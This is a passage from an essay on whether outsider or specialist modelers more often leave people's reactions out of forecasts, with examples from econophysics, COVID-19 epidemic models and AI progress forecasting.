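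Researchers could instead compare laboratories that paused with those that did not, as Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses on two sides of a border during the pandemic. If OpenAI's incidents also made its rivals more careful, this comparison would understate the effect. Audited compute disclosures would help by showing how much compute each company had moved away from research, and when.

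## Whether outside modelers miss these responses more often than insiders

Specialists were responsible for most of the best-known failures to account for people's reactions. Critics often blame such failures on the modeler's training. They say that a physicist who turns to markets expects traders to behave like particles, and that an economist would have known better. This explanation is plausible, since specialists spend years learning how the people they study behave.

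| Model | Who left out a response | Who pointed it out |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips curve as a policy menu | Economists | Other economists |
| Portfolio insurance | Finance professionals | A government commission, after the crash |
| Ebola projection of 2014 | Disease modelers at CDC | The modelers themselves |
| Report 9 | Epidemiologists at Imperial College | The epidemiologists themselves, then economists |

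IHME came closest to a newcomer's error in 2020, when it fitted a bell curve to COVID-19 deaths. It was known for its statistics on disease and death, not for simulating epidemics, and its curve didn't account for people taking fewer precautions once deaths fell.

A tally of models that omit people's reactions cannot show whether outsiders make this mistake more often, because insiders build most of the models in any field. Suppose insiders build 90 models and leave out people's reactions in 45, while outsiders build 10 and leave them out in 8. Insiders then account for 45 of the 53 omissions, even though their error rate is 50 percent and the outsiders' is 80 percent. A proper test would compare these rates across a large sample of models.

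It would also need a clear definition of an outsider. Neil Ferguson, who led the work on Report 9, trained as a theoretical physicist and then spent decades studying epidemics. Fischer Black, whose option formula underlay portfolio insurance, also trained as a physicist, but he developed the formula with an economist.

### Physicists in economics

The longest argument about outsiders concerns econophysics, in which physicists study markets with methods they developed for large numbers of particles. Four economists who sympathized with the field criticized it in *Worrying trends in econophysics* (Gallegati, Keen and colleagues, 2006). They credited it with important findings, mainly about finance and industry, but complained that physicists ignored earlier work by economists and resisted rigorous statistics. They also objected that physicists expected universal laws of economic activity and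 often modeled money like energy, which particles exchange without changing the total.

Suppose two people have $100 each. However they trade, they have $200 between them. If a bank then lends one of them $50 by adding it to his account, they have $250. A model with a fixed total cannot represent the new money, so it cannot produce a lending boom like the ones Soros described.

In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, the physicist Joseph McCauley agreed that assuming a fixed amount of money is silly, but said that the main research groups did not assume this. He also agreed that physicists had no reason to expect universal laws. One such law would give the same exponent for large price changes in every market, but the measured exponents range from about 2 to 7. Price changes of about 10 percent are a quarter as common as changes of about 5 percent if the exponent is 2, and 1/128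 as common if it is 7.

McCauley, however, refused to take guidance from economics textbooks. He thought the data had refuted their theory, in which people plan with foresight, and he advised physicists to study it mainly to avoid repeating its mistakes. His own group built its model from records of price changes. He also wrote that Soros was right about markets, but that nobody yet knew how to express his argument mathematically.

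The dispute only partly supports the claim about outsiders. Expecting universal laws is close to the mistake that Lucas criticized, since it treats numbers from one period as permanent. But none of the economists' four complaints is that outsiders forget that people react to forecasts, and McCauley took reflexivity more seriously than most economists did. Still, his method has a related weakness, because a model based on past prices cannot show how traders will behave once they use it, and he claimed accuracy only for "our era".

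Ten years later, Ormerod (2016), one of the four critics, found in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"* that the field still lacked awareness of economics and used weak statistics. He added that many physicists seemed to think good science was enough to win recognition, and gave little thought to what policymakers have an incentive to use.

Physicists also built some of the early models of herding. Cont and Bouchaud, who worked mainly at a physics laboratory near Paris, described one in *Herd behavior and aggregate fluctuations in financial markets* (2000). In their model, random links join traders into groups, and everyone in a group makes the same decision to buy, sell or do nothing. The price moves in proportion to the difference between buying and selling.

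Suppose 10,000 traders each buy or sell one share at random. If they decide independently, purchases and sales typically differ by about 100 shares. If they act in 100 groups of 100, the typical difference is about 1,000 shares. The groups in the model also vary in size, so occasionally a very large one trades and the price jumps. Extreme price changes are therefore far more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

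Cont and Bouchaud knew economists' earlier models of herding, in which people decide one at a time after watching those before them, but objected that orders in a real market arrive together. *Econophysics of Stock and Foreign Currency Exchange Markets* credits the economist Alan Kirman with first suggesting their approach of linking traders at random. But the traders in their model only imitate one another. Each group decides at random, regardless of what the price has just done, so a crash doesn't frighten anyone into selling.

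Physicists have in turn accused economists of misjudging people's reactions. Europhysics News' *Econophysics* (2019) complains that economists based their monetary policy tools on the assumption that people are rational and have infinite foresight. It notes that in 2003, five years before the 2008 crisis, Lucas declared the central problem of preventing depressions solved. Lucas had shown other economists that they were neglecting people's reactions. The models that followed his advice included these reactions, but assumed that people understood the economy much better than anyone does.

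### Economists in epidemiology

In 2020, economists were the outsiders in epidemic modeling. In *Behavioral Epidemiology Models*, a lecture at New York University, Bisin (2020) quoted the condition behind Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths, that nobody would change their behavior. He called this a "zero-probability scenario for economists", whose core job is to model such changes. Ferguson and colleagues had also called the condition unlikely, so the two sides disagreed mostly about whether such a scenario is worth publishing.

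Bisin and Moro (2020) make a stronger criticism in *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior*, which applies the Lucas critique to lockdown rules. Suppose officials plan to close a city when cases reach one level and reopen it when they fall to another. They choose these levels using a model in which nobody is cautious voluntarily, aiming to keep hospitals nearly full but not overwhelmed. But people also stay home on their own, so many beds remain empty and the lockdown is stricter than necessary. Fewer people are immune when the city reopens, and the next wave may overwhelm the hospitals.

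Economists also had the advantage of looking for reactions outside the epidemic. *Challenges of integrating economics into epidemiological analysis of emerging infectious diseases*, by Dangerfield, Fenichel and colleagues, gives the example of school closures. Closing schools slows infection, but it also keeps some nurses at home with their children, which makes treatment worse. A model that follows only the virus would leave out this effect.

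The economists' numbers were unrealistic even when they included people's reactions. In Bisin and Moro's simulated city, voluntary caution lowers the share of people ill at the peak from 45 to 32 percent and the share who ever catch the virus from 88 to 77 percent. Atkeson estimated that probably no more than 2 percent of Americans were infected at any one time. About 0.8 percent of the simulated population dies, compared with about 0.7 percent, or 2.2 million people, in Report 9's projection for the United States, which assumed no caution.

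This comparison shows that a modeler can include the right kind of reaction and still make it much too weak. Bisin and Moro took the strength of the reaction from another study. The comparison is not a fair test of accuracy, because their simulation had no lockdown and they were studying mechanisms, not making forecasts.

### Why specialists leave out what they know

Epidemiologists knew that people react to disease without economists telling them. *The spread of awareness and its impact on epidemic outbreaks* (Funk, Gilad and colleagues, 2009) modeled how people learn of a nearby disease by seeing it or hearing about it, and then protect themselves. In 2011, epidemiologists, economists, ecologists and mathematicians jointly published a model of people's behavior during influenza outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Meet greet or retreat during influenza outbreaks*. Ferguson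 himself published *Capturing Human Behaviour* in *Nature* in 2007, an article cited in *Towards a characterization of behavior-disease models* (2011). Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for what Report 9 left out.

Yet specialists kept leaving reactions out of their models. Funk, Bansal and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Nine challenges in incorporating the dynamics of behaviour in infectious diseases models* that modelers had traditionally used static parameters. This practice persisted through the pandemic. LeJeune, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues (2024) found in *Formulating human risk response in epidemic models* that 1,083 recent articles cited at least one of two well-known reviews of behavior in epidemic models, but many of these articles did not include behavior in their own models.

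A better explanation is that modelers leave out reactions because the model's purpose doesn't require them, they have little data on behavior, or they want a simple baseline. Assuming fixed behavior is often good enough for forecasting next week's deaths, but longer forecasts need an estimate of how people will respond, and before 2020 modelers had little to base one on. Edmunds, Eames and Keogh-Brown (2013), in *Capturing human behaviour*, wrote that people surely respond to changes in the risk they perceive, "but how?" A modeler who cannot answer that has to invent a number to include the response, but can leave behavior fixed and at least have an assumption everyone understands.

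Training doesn't seem to be the main cause, because it would lead the same people to make the same omission whatever they were modeling. But IHME replaced its bell curve within months with a model in which governments respond to deaths, and LeJeune and colleagues describe many new ways of including behavior that appeared as the pandemic went on. Epidemiologists' training had not changed, but they had seen people react and could measure how much. They also had more reason to care about the problem, so the change doesn't prove that missing data had been the obstacle.

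Outsiders built some of the models that include people's reactions. Weitz and colleagues, whose model produced plateaus and waves in COVID-19 deaths, worked in departments of biology, physics and industrial engineering. Alessandro Vespignani, who helped compare behavioral models of the first wave, is a physicist. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) argues that physics is highly relevant to models in which behavior and disease affect each other.

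A model's purpose does not excuse every omission. Report 9 compared policies, and an economist taught the Lucas critique as a student would probably have asked sooner how people would behave when hospitals overflowed. Training also seems to influence how modelers describe people. Cont and Bouchaud's traders form clusters like particles, while Bisin and Moro rank their citizens by risk aversion, a familiar idea in economics.

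### Forecasting without a home field

AI forecasting is too new to have a settled discipline of its own, so it is hard to say who its outsiders are. A machine-learning researcher may know what a laboratory can do with twice as much compute, but she has no special knowledge of whether investors will pay for it or voters will object. An economist who studies investment may never have trained a model. Each is an insider on only part of the forecast.

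Epidemiologists' reasons for leaving out reactions apply at least as strongly to AI forecasting. The AI Futures Project chose to forecast progress at the fastest feasible pace, and METR's exponential curve is about as simple as a baseline can be. Forecasters also have very little data on restraint, because the first substantial pauses came in the summer of 2026. Epidemiologists could measure people's caution in one wave and test the estimate on the next, but AI forecasters have only one history to learn from.

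Recruiting economists would therefore help less than one might hope. They could suggest how to model investors, as GATE does with rational expectations, but they could not supply the missing measurements. A forecaster's background is also a poor guide to whether her model includes the reactions that matter. A reader can learn more by asking a few questions about the model itself:

- Who can react? A model may let investors respond to better AI systems while governments do nothing.
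- What do they react to? If people respond to the published forecast as well as to events, the forecaster has to count her own announcement among the causes.
- How fast do they react? Traders sold within hours in October 1987, but people setting wages took years to adjust to lower inflation.
- In which direction does the reaction push the outcome, and could that change? Alarming forecasts of AI progress may attract money at first and lead to restrictions later.
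- Do the data behind the model already contain the reaction? If they do, adding it again counts it twice. If nobody has ever reacted in that way before, even a perfect fit to the data cannot show how large the effect will be.
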